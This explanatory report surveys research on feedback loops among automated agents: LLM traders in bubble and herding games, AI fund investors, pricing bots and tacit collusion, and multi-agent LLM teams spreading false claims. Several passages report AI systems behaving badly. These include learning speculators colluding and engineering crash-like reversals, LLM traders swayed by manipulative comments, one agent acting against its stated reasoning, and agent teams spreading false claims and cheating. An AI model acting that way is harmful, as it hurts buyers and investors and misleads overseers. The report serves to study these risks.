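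One GPT-3.5 bubble ended after an agent lowered its forecast by €2.50 in round 39, even though its written reasoning still predicted a rise. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower forecast to the randomness built into the model's answers. Someone reading the agents' stated reasons would not have known that the price was about to turn.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models copy other traders. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each agent receives a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. Agents see the current price and all earlier trades, and one trades each round. The paper compares four models, all since superseded, with 32 finance professionals in London who had played the same game in an earlier study.

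In the first version of the game, the price fully reflects what each trade reveals, so traders always do best by following their own hints. The models did so in 61 percent of decisions and the professionals in 46 percent. In the second version, the price adjusts slowly, and copying the crowd is sometimes profitable. The models followed their own hints in 97 percent of decisions and the professionals in 51 percent. The models never copied the crowd, although doing so would have been profitable in 37 percent of their decisions.

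That changed when Hansen and Lee added a line to the prompt to tell the models when copying was profitable. The models then copied the crowd in 47 percent of decisions, and the share of decisions in which copying was profitable rose from 37 to 82 percent. The likely reason is a feedback loop in which each copied trade adds to a run of one-sided trades, making copying more attractive to the next agent. The agents' average expected winnings in the game's currency rose from 3.8 to 15, so a firm that tunes its agents for profit has a reason to create this loop.

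The models acted independently in the original game partly by mistake. In nearly two-thirds of the reasoning passages, they valued the asset at 70 or 30 from the hint alone and ignored what earlier trades revealed. Two agents with bad hints bought at 15.52 even though four earlier sales had shown that the asset was probably worthless. Such agents behave like value traders with a fixed estimate of what the asset is worth. Their trades help correct unjustified price moves but also hold back justified ones.

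When red labels stood for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If many firms had been running the older model, their agents would all have traded in the wrong direction together, even without reacting to one another.

### How alike are the most capable models?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and fair value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's orders that the price gap explained, then compared the remainders across all 21 pairs of models. The remainders matched more closely in pairs that were more capable on general benchmarks. Sharing a provider made no detectable difference.

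The statistics may overstate the link with capability, because the 21 pairs reuse the same seven models and so are not independent observations. A matching remainder may also come from two models responding sensibly to the same trend rather than from a shared error.

Correlation limits how far individual reactions cancel out in a crowd. If each of N agents has a remainder with variance σ² and any two correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is

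ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

The second term approaches zero as N grows, leaving the first as a floor. Ross and colleagues estimate a single model's variance at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which implies that ρ is about 0.48.

Correlation sets the size of the first push on the price, while loop gain sets how far that push spreads. The table applies both to 100 agents and measures everything relative to one agent's typical remainder:

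| Agents' remainders | First push | Final effect at a loop gain of 0.2 | Final effect at a loop gain of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Correlated at 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 3.5 |

So correlated agents in a calm market can move the price more than independent agents in a volatile one. At a loop gain of 1 or more, correlation only affects how soon the runaway price move becomes visible.

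Ross and colleagues then had the models trade in a simulated market with one asset, whose fair value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price tracked fair value more closely. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite responded most strongly to mispricing, trading about 1.51 units per dollar, with an average pricing error of $1.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded least strongly, trading 1.15 units per dollar, with an average error of $2.10.

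The agents that track fair value best in a deep market would be the first to destabilize the price in a thin one, because they react most strongly. Under the paper's price rule, the share of the gap that agents remove each round equals their reaction strength times the market impact. The price settles only if that share is below 2, the limit for price-correcting agents with up-to-date information. If orders stayed proportional to the gap, Gemini's agents would destabilize the price once one unit of average order moved it by more than about $1.32. For Sonnet's agents, the limit would be $1.74.

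In a final test, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. With only language-model agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Sonnet's orders moved the price toward fair value only 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

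The test is harsh, since real commentary is rarely unanimous. It also shows agents initially pushing the price in the same direction more than it shows a runaway feedback loop. If agents believe the comments, they should drive the price of an asset worth $100 down to between $70 and $80 and then stop, because they no longer think it is overpriced.

### Runs on an investment fund

A loop can also form without trend followers if each investor who leaves makes staying less attractive for the rest. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied this in a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. One who stays receives

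2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and W is the number who withdraw. The factor 1.25 reflects the cost of selling assets in a hurry. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws, 1 if 20 others do and 0.79 if 29 others do. When θ is between 0.5 and about 0.76, "everyone stays" and "everyone leaves" are therefore both self-fulfilling.

The experiment compared two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a method that estimates the payoff of each action and updates those estimates by trial and error. After 500,000 practice rounds, these investors all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above.

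The Q-learning investors did much worse when the fund could default, often withdrawing even when staying was clearly better. The fund paid out in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing, which kept the average return the same as before. Each default cuts an investor's estimate of the value of staying by 10 percent. At θ = 0.8, the true value of staying is 1.6 if everyone stays, but five defaults in a row push an initially accurate estimate below 1. The investor then withdraws and can discover that staying is better only through random experiments, which become rarer over time. As more investors make this mistake, the others' returns from staying also fall.

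The second kind of investor, built on the language model DeepSeek R1, worked out the average return and ignored the default risk. But when θ was in the range where both outcomes are self-fulfilling, investors with identical prompts guessed differently about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. They agreed much more when each received a slightly different private signal of θ, because their reasoning converged on the same cutoff.

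In an interview about the study, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) presents language models as the safer choice for financial stability and Q-learning as the more predictable one. The language models decided only once, without seeing anyone else leave, so the conclusion about them covers only the first wave of withdrawals. At θ = 0.6, if 21 investors left in the first wave, the other nine would do better to follow. A partial withdrawal could therefore become a full run if investors had a second chance to decide.

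### Speculators who exploit trend followers

The agents in Ross and colleagues' market traded alongside people who bought and sold at random. Profit-seeking agents may behave differently when the other traders follow trends.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that learn by trial and error. The speculators learned to keep their profits above the competitive level without communicating. According to Goldstein (2026), they did this by trading less aggressively against one another, which also made the market less liquid. Trading less aggressively lowered their own gain, but an order of a given size moves the price further in a less liquid market, so other traders' loop gain may rise.

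Later work adds the ability to plan. In Dou (2026), *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, speculators trade alongside trend followers and arbitrageurs with limited funds. When trend following is strong, the speculators learn to buy together, let the trend followers push the price higher and then sell together, which causes a crash-like reversal. A simple explanation is that stronger trend following means a higher loop gain. At a loop gain of 0.2, a $1 push on the price grows to $1.25, but at 0.8 it grows to $5, so the same purchase creates a much larger bubble to sell into.

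These speculators are reinforcement learners, not language models, and no published experiment has shown language-model traders discovering the strategy. J. Bradford De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that rational speculators can profit in the same way, by amplifying trend followers. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives this result for learning agents on an automated exchange. It also derives a threshold at which market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, stop doing so. The collapse shows hysteresis, meaning that restoring the conditions just before it is not enough to bring the market makers back.

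### A simulated market with AI advisers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI advisers that manage the savings of many individual clients. The advisers trade 20 large American shares whose underlying returns come from daily records for 1990 to 2022. They follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, but Kohli set the correlation between their opinions to match the one Ross and colleagues measured.

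Every agent also runs a daily automatic risk check, called an overlay. Half the agents reduce their clients' holdings when volatility rises above a target. Three in ten halve a client's holdings once the portfolio has fallen 15 percent from its peak.

Kohli derives the loop gain for a simpler overlay, the portfolio insurance rule that many funds followed in 1987. The $100 million fund in the previous section sold $12 million of shares when prices fell 10 percent. That is 1.2 percent of its wealth for every 1 percent fall, so its reaction strength r is 1.2. For any fund that follows the rule, r = (m − 1)e, where m is the value of the fund's shares divided by its cushion above the floor (3 in the example) and e is the fraction of its wealth held in shares (0.6). The formula subtracts 1 because the fall in prices already reduces the value of its shares, so the fund needs to sell less.

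Three more quantities turn one fund's reaction into a loop gain:

- f, the share of the agents' wealth that follows the overlay;
- a, the agents' share of the whole market;
- M, the market impact, or the percentage by which prices fall when agents sell 1 percent of the market.

If prices fall by 1 percent, the agents sell f × r × a percent of the market, and that sale lowers prices by a further f × r × a × M percent. This is the loop gain:

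k = f × r × a × M.

The initial fall grows to 1/(1 − k) times its size, and setting k = 1 gives the critical share of the market at which the loop runs away:

a* = 1/(f × r × M).

Suppose that half the agents' wealth follows the rule and that selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by 5 percent. If agents manage 5 percent of the market, k = 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.15, so a 1 percent fall becomes 1.18 percent. The critical share is one-third, or one-sixth if market impact doubles because buyers withdraw.

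### Why the cascades stayed finite

The formula assumes impact grows in proportion to the amount sold, but in Kohli's full model it grows with the square root of the amount sold that buyers have not yet absorbed, a pattern researchers find in real markets. Unabsorbed sales worth one day's trading move a share by about one typical daily move, and four times as much moves it only twice as far. Each further sale lowers the price by less than the one before, so the loop gain drops as the cascade grows, and the cascade dies out.

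If unabsorbed sales F lower the price by d = c√F, and agents respond to a fall of d by selling F = b·d, then d = c√(b·d). The fall therefore stops at d = c²b, which is finite however strongly the agents react.

The square root makes price impact per unit sold largest for the smallest sales, so even a minor disturbance could grow until it reached c²b if agents responded to every tiny move. The agents in the simulation trade only when their holdings are far enough from target, so they ignore some of these moves.

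Volatility counteracts the flattening because impact in the model is proportional to current volatility, so selling during a panic moves prices further. When Kohli also tried a version in which buyers retreat more sharply under stress, the effect of the agents' trading grew without bound in one of three simulated markets. Whether cascades stay finite therefore depends on how willing other investors are to keep buying, which was also decisive in the 2010 flash crash.

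### How large the simulated losses were

Kohli measures the danger by how far the agents' own trading pushed down the share index in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods.

| Agents' share of the market | Fall in the index caused by agents in five days |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | at least 0.62 percent |
| 5 percent | at least 1.41 percent |
| 15 percent | at least 2.16 percent |

Doubling the agents' share raises this loss by almost 40 percent, close to what the square-root rule predicts. Ordinary volatility rises only from 19.5 percent a year without agents to 19.7 percent when they manage 15 percent of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the problem. The always-on agents cause losses about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by advisers that hold the same views but review each client only once a month.

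Kohli also replayed past crises with agents added. In the 2020 pandemic crash, the 20 shares fell 39.7 percent from peak to trough. Agents managing 10 percent of the market would have deepened that fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they made the trough about 1.5 points shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. The agents do the most damage in fast crashes, when everyone's risk rules trigger sales within a few days.

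The 2020 figure may be too high. The replay adds the effect of the simulated agents' sales to that year's actual returns as if those returns included no automatic selling, but the historical fall already reflects sales by real funds with volatility targets.

### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated markets, with agents managing 5 percent of the market.

| Remedy | Change in the five-day loss |
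|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | no measurable change |
| More personalized advice | 3 to 6 percent larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24 percent smaller |
| Varying the agents' risk thresholds and other overlay settings | 52 percent smaller |
| Limiting the agents to 10 percent of daily volume once they pass 20 percent | 35 percent smaller |
| The last three together | 63 percent smaller |

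The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients. It reduced the loss by 59 to 70 percent under each of 14 alternative assumptions, including proportional market impact. In the version where one of the three markets collapsed without the remedy, all three stayed stable with it. The remedy's three measures overlap, since together they would have cut the loss by about 76 percent if each had worked as well in combination as it did alone.

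Varying the thresholds helps because it spreads out the selling. If every agent halves its holdings at a loss of exactly 15 percent, they all sell at once when losses reach that point. With thresholds scattered between 10 and 20 percent, the agents may eventually sell just as much, but any small price fall triggers only a few of them.

Spreading trades over several days gives buyers time to absorb the sales. The delay does no harm here, because agents that sell when prices fall act like momentum traders.

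The best remedy depends on the rule that causes the selling. When all agents used volatility targets, varying the settings cut the loss by 65 percent, while slower trading cut it by 19 percent. When all agents used loss limits, slower trading cut the loss by 34 percent, and varying the settings made no clear difference. Volatility targets mostly respond to turbulence that began outside the agents' trading, which slower selling cannot change. Loss limits cause large sudden sales, which do less damage when spread out. Clients' portfolios also differ in risk, so their loss limits take effect at different times even when the settings are the same.

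### Shared models or shared risk rules?

Ross and colleagues attribute the danger to models that reason alike, while Kohli finds that replacing one dominant provider with ten leaves market-wide selling unchanged. Much of this disagreement comes from how the two simulated markets work. Ross and colleagues' market has a single asset, so agents that agree can only buy or sell together. Kohli's agents choose among 20 stocks, so when they agree, they usually sell one stock to buy another. This crowds them into the same companies without lowering the index much.

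Shared models do matter in Kohli's market when they make the same mistake about all shares at once. When the agents of a provider with 80 percent of clients received a false, pessimistic signal, the index fell by 1.05 percent. When the same signal went to the agents of one of ten equal providers, it fell by 0.19 percent. When every provider's agents received the signal, the index fell by about 1.2 percent regardless of how many providers there were. Spreading clients across providers therefore limits the damage from a fault in one model, but not from bad information that reaches them all.

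In Hansen and Lee's experiment, by contrast, the models copied the crowd less than professionals did, so wider use of AI might lead to fewer bubbles. But the experiment did not include automatic risk rules, and the models copied more once Hansen and Lee pointed out the profit in copying in the prompt. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI could stabilize the financial system or make it riskier, depending on how AI users respond to one another.

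In Kohli's simulation, most of the damage seems to come from risk rules that respond to the same outside turbulence on the same day, which enlarges the first push. Kohli instead attributes the size of the first push to shared models and its spread to automatic risk rules. But the estimated loop gain was only 0.06, which magnifies a fall by about 6 percent, even with proportional impact, an overlay on every agent and agents managing up to 20 percent of the market. Kohli's index for forecasting losses also worked equally well without its loop-gain term. The loop-gain estimate may understate the danger in a crisis, because it averages over calm and turbulent days and counts only reactions to the previous day's price.

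The two explanations could also overlap in practice. Kohli's agents have risk rules that are separate from their opinions, so diversifying the models doesn't change the rules. But an agent built on a language model might choose its own threshold for cutting losses. If thousands of agents used the same model and got similar thresholds, the shared model would create a shared risk rule. None of these experiments tests that case.

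### How far such agents trade today

Anand and colleagues report that institutional investors already use AI to process market data and generate trading signals, and that Q-learning is widespread in algorithmic trading. Investors use language models mainly for analysis and advice. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 percent said they used them to help with portfolio decisions. Neither figure measures the use of agents that place orders without a person's approval.

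Trading firms guard their methods, and there are no public data on how many of them allow language-model agents to do this or how much money is involved. Kohli's simulation assumes market shares of 1 to 15 percent, so its losses are estimates of what could happen at those levels of adoption, not of the risk in today's markets.

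## When do pricing bots spiral, cycle or settle?

Pricing bots settle if each charges the most profitable price given its rivals' prices, and if a seller's own price affects its sales more than all its rivals' prices combined. They can spiral if they set their prices as a multiple of a rival's price without regard to sales, and they cycle if they undercut one another and then raise their prices again. Settled prices can still be bad for buyers, because learning algorithms can settle well above the competitive price. Meeting a stability condition doesn't rule this out.

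### The most profitable reply to a rival's price

Suppose n sellers offer similar products, and seller i sells

qᵢ = a − pᵢ + g × (sum of rivals' prices)

units. The seller loses one unit for each dollar it adds to its own price and gains g units for each dollar that a rival adds. If a unit costs c, profit is (pᵢ − c)qᵢ. This is highest when a + c − 2pᵢ + g × (sum of rivals' prices) = 0, so the best price is

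pᵢ = (a + c)/2 + (g/2) × (sum of rivals' prices).

The slope of a seller's reply to each rival's price is g/2. When a rival's price rise brings in extra demand, the seller takes half the benefit as a higher price and half as extra sales.

The gain matrix therefore has zeros on the diagonal and g/2 everywhere else. Each row adds up to (n − 1)g/2, which is also the spectral radius, and prices settle if it is below 1. Pricing researchers usually assume something stronger. For example, Wu and Zeevi (2026) assume in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* that a seller's own price affects its sales more than all rivals' prices combined, which here means (n − 1)g < 1. The spectral radius is then below one half, however many sellers there are. The assumption is mild, since it only requires that every seller loses sales when all raise their prices by the same amount. It also ensures that prices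 settle when sellers differ, because each row still adds up to less than one half and the spectral radius cannot exceed the largest row total.

When the spectral radius is below one half, the feedback loop less than doubles the effect of any lasting change. For example, if every seller's cost rises by $1, each seller's best price rises by 50 cents at first and by less than $1 in total after all the sellers have reacted to each other.

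### Rules that ignore sales

In a market with two such sellers, the formula changes a seller's price by at most 50 cents for each dollar the rival's price changes. In the 2011 Amazon book spiral, bordeebook's rule changed its price by $1.27 for each dollar. The size of the formula's price change depends on how buyers respond, whereas a markup rule makes the same change even if nobody buys.

A bot that matches its rival's price has a gain of 1. Two such bots have a loop gain of 1, so they hold whatever price they start at, even if it isn't the competitive price.

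The formula also assumes that a small price difference moves only a few buyers. When several sellers offer an identical product on one page, a small difference can move nearly all of them. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) reports that about 82 percent of Amazon's sales go through the "Buy Box", which features one offer per product. Price is the most important factor in who gets the box, so a seller often does best by charging slightly less than its rival. Its price then moves one for one with the rival's, a slope of 1, which is twice the limit that protects sellers of similar products.

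### Undercutting and resetting

Suppose two bots can charge between $2 and $10. Each undercuts the other by $1, but jumps to $10 when undercutting would take it below $2. Taking turns, they charge $10, $9, $8 and so on down to $2, then $10 again. The prices stay within the limits but never settle, because each bot always responds to the other's price with a different one.

The jump at the bottom keeps prices from converging, as a similar jump did for the earlier bot that switched between $10 and $12. Prices of $2 and $3 differ by $1, but the replies to them differ by $8.

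Over the nine steps of the cycle, the lower of the two prices averages $5.11. If the bots stopped at the floor, buyers would pay $2. The cycle continues only if the rival also raises its price after a reset. If the rival stays at $2 because it is making the sales, the seller that reset its price makes none.

### What researchers have observed on Amazon

Chen and colleagues collected prices for 1,641 best-selling products over about four months in 2014 and 2015. They identified 543 sellers whose prices changed often and tracked a rival's price so closely that a program was probably setting them. The Buy Box price stayed the same throughout for 20 percent of products without such a seller, compared with 2 percent of products with one.

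They saw no runaway prices, which is reassuring about popular products but less so about obscure ones. Popular products have many sellers, and a single seller with a fixed price holds down the price of every bot that matches the lowest offer. The book in the 2011 spiral had only two new copies listed.

Later evidence shows that competition weakened as sellers changed their pricing rules. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2026) found that sellers who began using a repricing tool cut their prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by about 10 percent. Repricing companies then developed resetting strategies to escape these price wars. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent, about enough to cancel the earlier fall, although the two estimates cover different sets of markets.

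In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, which is what a seller without competitors would choose. The seller that resets can choose where the cycle starts and ends, so it places the most profitable price in the middle. Cycling was still fairly rare in the data, but the model suggests it could spread.

### An experiment with rule-based bots

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which 966 people built pricing bots. Pairs of bots competed for 50 rounds, and participants could revise their bots after each of five games. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, the product cost nothing to supply, and the cheaper seller made the only sale in each round. Participants chose a starting price, a rule for setting the next price after winning a sale, another for after losing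 one, and what the bot would do if a rule produced a price outside the limits.

The price ceiling ruled out an upward spiral. The last setting determined whether an undercutting bot that reached the minimum price stayed there or reset to the maximum, which could start a cycle. Hillenbrand and colleagues gave everyone the same price limits, so the experiment does not show how a lower ceiling would have changed prices.

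They did vary the help that participants received:

| Help on the dashboard | Average market price |
|---|---|
| None | 3.43 |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| Warning against price wars | 4.13 |
| Warning, and a chatbot that encouraged profitable strategies | 4.15 |
| Warning, and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| Warning, and one-click price matching with advice to start at 10 | 5.28 |

The menu offered an undercutting rule, a matching rule and a cycling rule. About 30 percent of the bots in the group given the menu used the cycling rule, and their markets had more volatile prices. People without the menu rarely built a cycling bot. Hillenbrand and colleagues suspect that real sellers cycle mainly because repricing companies promote it.

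Starting prices explained much of the difference between the groups. The kind of help no longer had a significant effect once the analysis accounted for starting prices. This result is expected with matching bots, because their loop gain of 1 preserves the starting price. High prices lasted only when neither bot undercut aggressively.

Hillenbrand and colleagues also let language models design the bots. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than unaided people. Newer models with reasoning turned on mostly chose matching rules with high starting prices. When two reasoning models faced each other, whether different models or copies of the same one, the price averaged 5.20, though this figure comes from only 15 pairs.

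### Stable prices above the competitive level

Every price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium in that experiment. If both bots keep their price after a sale and match the rival's after losing a sale, neither can gain more than a trivial amount by using a different rule. We can therefore infer little from stability about how much buyers pay. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes a market with two sellers, only three possible prices and 101 Nash equilibria.

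Learning algorithms can find the expensive equilibria by themselves. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the investment-fund experiment. In their standard two-seller market, a unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. The most profitable reply to a rival's price has a slope of about 0.42 near the competitive price, so sellers that only maximized their immediate profit would settle there. The Q-learning sellers settled at higher prices without any instruction to cooperate.

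Rewards and punishments kept prices high. If one seller cut its price, the other cut too, and both later returned to the high price. Because the effect of a price cut faded, this market would pass a stability test. Economists call the outcome algorithmic collusion because prices stay above the competitive level without an agreement.

How prices move depends on how the sellers learn. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reviews studies in which Q-learning sellers stopped colluding when they experimented enough or when they moved from their training environment to a new market. It also reports little evidence that real sellers commonly use Q-learning.

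Wu and Zeevi studied sellers that estimate demand from their own sales. If sellers ignored rivals' prices and experimented too little, chance determined where prices settled. Of three simulations with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. Sellers that included rivals' prices in their estimates converged to the competitive price and earned more than those that did not.

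Field evidence is also mixed. In German towns with two competing gas stations, margins rose by 28 percent after both adopted pricing software, Bichler and colleagues report. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that margins did not rise when only one adopted it. On Amazon, Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao found lower prices where algorithms were widespread and shoppers compared few options, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. One possible explanation is that sellers' programs also learn to bid less for advertising, which lowers their costs.

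If g stays the same, each new seller raises the spectral radius (n − 1)g/2 and brings prices closer to instability. But adding sellers also makes collusion harder to sustain, both in theory and in laboratory experiments with people. Most simulations of algorithmic collusion have only two sellers, so they may overstate the risk of collusion in markets with many sellers.

### Does it help if bots update at different times?

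In most simulations, sellers change their prices all together or in strict turns. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, gave two Q-learning sellers random update times and varied how often both updated at once. They measured collusion with an index that is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits, and checked how the sellers reacted to forced price cuts.

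| What a bot knows about its rival's price | Both always update together | They update separately |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | collusion, if the bots rarely experiment | close to competitive |
| The average since its own last update | strong collusion, with punishment | hardly any punishment, profits barely above those of untrained bots |
| The current price | strong collusion, with punishment | collusion and punishment persist |

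Bots with no information about their rival cannot punish it, so their collusion works differently. When both charge a low price, each bot's estimate of what that price earns gradually falls. If they update together, both switch to the high price at about the same time and earn more. If they update separately, the first to switch earns little because its rival still charges the low price, so it switches back.

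Separate updating therefore offers the least protection where bots can see current prices, which is common online. Chen and colleagues describe an Amazon service that sends sellers price updates in near real time. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms could make collusion harder by giving bots prices averaged over time instead of current prices.

Updating prices less often would make a spiral easier to catch, but requiring sellers to update simultaneously may help them coordinate. Since 2001, Western Australia has required gas stations to change prices at the same time once a day. The rule aimed to help drivers compare prices, but most academic studies link it to higher prices and tacit collusion.

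Restricting information also has drawbacks. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) warns that banning all implicit exchange of information could exclude algorithms that find competitive prices. Wu and Zeevi's sellers, for example, needed rivals' prices to estimate demand correctly. Because they learned from past prices, publishing prices after a delay might preserve much of this benefit while making it harder for sellers to punish rivals quickly.

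### When weaker reactions soften competition

A rule that weakens bots' reactions can prevent spirals, but it can either increase or reduce competition. The prospect of a strong reaction deters sellers from cutting prices, but if one of them cuts anyway, that reaction drives prices down.

Suppose each of two sellers expects the other to follow its price with slope r. Raising its own price by $1 then loses one unit directly but wins back g × r units, because the rival becomes more expensive too. With no production costs, the price at which neither wants to move is

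p = a/(2 − g − gr).

In this case, limiting reactions helps buyers because it lowers the price. With a = 2.5 and g = 0.4, the values in Wu and Zeevi's simulation, the price is 1.56 if neither seller expects the other to follow, 1.79 at r = 0.5, and 2.08, the collusive price, at r = 1.

When products are identical, the same limit can keep prices high. Suppose two sellers charge $10 and a rule allows each to pass on only half of a rival's price change. If one cuts to $9, the other can drop only to $9.50 and loses its customers. The first seller has no reason to cut further, so buyers pay $9. Without the rule, undercutting could bring the price down to cost.

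Slowing only some sellers can also raise prices. If one of Wu and Zeevi's two sellers rarely changed its price and the other replied at once, the slow seller would charge 1.63, expecting the other to follow, and the fast one would charge 1.58. Both prices are above the competitive 1.56. The effect grows when buyers switch more readily, and at g = 0.9 the two prices are 34 and 15 percent above the competitive level. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) likewise argues that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices without collusion.

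The Justice Department alleged one-sided damping in software from RealPage that recommends rents to American landlords. The software's "governor" allegedly applied increases in full but replaced decreases with a lagged average. For example, if the ideal rent alternates between $1,000 and $900 and the software passes on only half of each fall, the average is $975 instead of $950. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would require the governor to treat rises and falls alike. Hillenbrand and colleagues think this remedy may be too narrow, because the dashboard features in their experiment raised prices without treating rises and falls differently.

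A rule could instead limit only how far a bot follows its rivals' prices upwards. This would stop spirals like the booksellers' but still allow undercutting. It would also make resets less profitable, because they are profitable only if rivals follow. A working paper by Eunsun Kim, described in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that Amazon may help keep prices high by following rivals' increases. None of these studies tested such a limit, and sellers may hesitate to cut a price if they expect it to be hard to raise again.

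## What happens when language-model agents feed one another's output?

When language-model agents read one another's output, false claims and bad habits can spread, and the volume of messages can grow. In experiments, false claims and cheating have spread to most of a team within a few rounds. It is harder to establish whether this is runaway growth in the strict sense, because agents also make new mistakes, which are hard to distinguish from copied ones in short experiments. Studies of message volume have found loops without a stopping rule but did not measure whether the volume grew in any of them.

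### How a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, sidestep the problem of measuring text by counting the agents that rely on a claim. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i relies on it in the current round. Two rates drive the model:

- b, the adoption rate, is the probability that reading a neighbor who relies on the claim makes an agent rely on it in the next round;
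- d, the correction rate, is the probability that an agent drops the claim from one round to the next.

An agent stays clear of the claim only if every neighbor fails to pass it on. Neighbor j fails with probability 1 − b·sⱼ, so at least one neighbor succeeds with probability 1 − Π(1 − b·sⱼ), where Π multiplies over all neighbors. This gives

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − d)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − Π(1 − b·sⱼ(t))].

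The first term covers agents that already rely on the claim and keep it, and the second covers new adopters. While the claim is rare, the square bracket is close to b times the sum of the neighbors' sⱼ, and 1 − sᵢ is close to 1. Let A be the communication graph written as a table, with a 1 where agent i reads agent j and a 0 elsewhere. Then

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − d)I + bA]·s(t).

The long-run growth factor per round is 1 − d + bρ, where ρ is the spectral radius of A. The claim grows if this factor exceeds 1, which means

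bρ > d.

This is the small-gain condition in reverse. Each link has a gain of b/d because an agent that rarely drops a claim has many rounds to pass it on.

Xie and colleagues estimated the two rates by planting a random codeword in groups of five agents and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each layout.

| Layout | b | d | Spectral radius | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
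|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100 percent |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92 percent |
| Chain with a few random return links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 82 percent |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98 percent |

The formula predicts that the number of agents using the codeword will at first more than double each round in the hub and the fully linked group. It predicts no growth in the chain, yet the codeword reached 92 percent of agents there. The formula's condition for growth describes the long run, whereas a message needs only four steps to pass down a chain of five agents. A false claim can therefore reach every agent without a loop if each one faithfully repeats what it reads.

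The adoption rate also depends on the layout. An agent that read four others had only a 37 percent chance of picking up the codeword from any one of them, but an 84 percent chance of picking it up from at least one. A rate measured in one layout may therefore be wrong for another.

Correction (d) was close to zero in every layout. If d is exactly zero, a claim grows in any group that contains a loop, however small b is. But this test may understate correction, because agents have no reason to drop a meaningless codeword, and once all five had repeated it, Xie and colleagues counted them all as still using it for the rest of the trial. Their logs of deliberately planted false claims are more informative. In six popular frameworks for building agent teams, d was between 0 and 0.02. A separate fit in the same paper gives 0.08 and 0.10 for two of those frameworks, so correction seems weak, but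 its exact strength is unknown.

Xie and colleagues also tested a plausible error, an outdated notice about where a project's data was stored. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, even in teams with a reviewer. In the sixth, an average of 89 percent of agents did. However, the notice was in the first agent's instructions, so the agents had good reason to trust it.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In two frameworks with a coordinating agent, an error that started with the coordinator infected the whole team. When it started with a worker, the infection rates were only 10 and 16 percent. A model with the same b on every link and no correction cannot produce this difference, because a worker's error would also reach everyone eventually. The coordinators evidently adopted workers' claims much less readily than workers adopted the coordinators'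 claims. A model of such a team therefore needs a full gain matrix, with a separate entry for each direction.

### Amplifying one error and piling up new ones

A small spectral radius does not guarantee accurate work. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, update a short record twelve times by fixed arithmetic rules. In the chain, one agent made each update. In the star, four agents proposed each update and a judge decided it. In the mesh, four agents made proposals, read one another's, revised their own and voted.

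For each layout, Parks and Alharthi computed the matrix

M = (I − 0.9P)⁻¹ = I + 0.9P + (0.9P)² + …,

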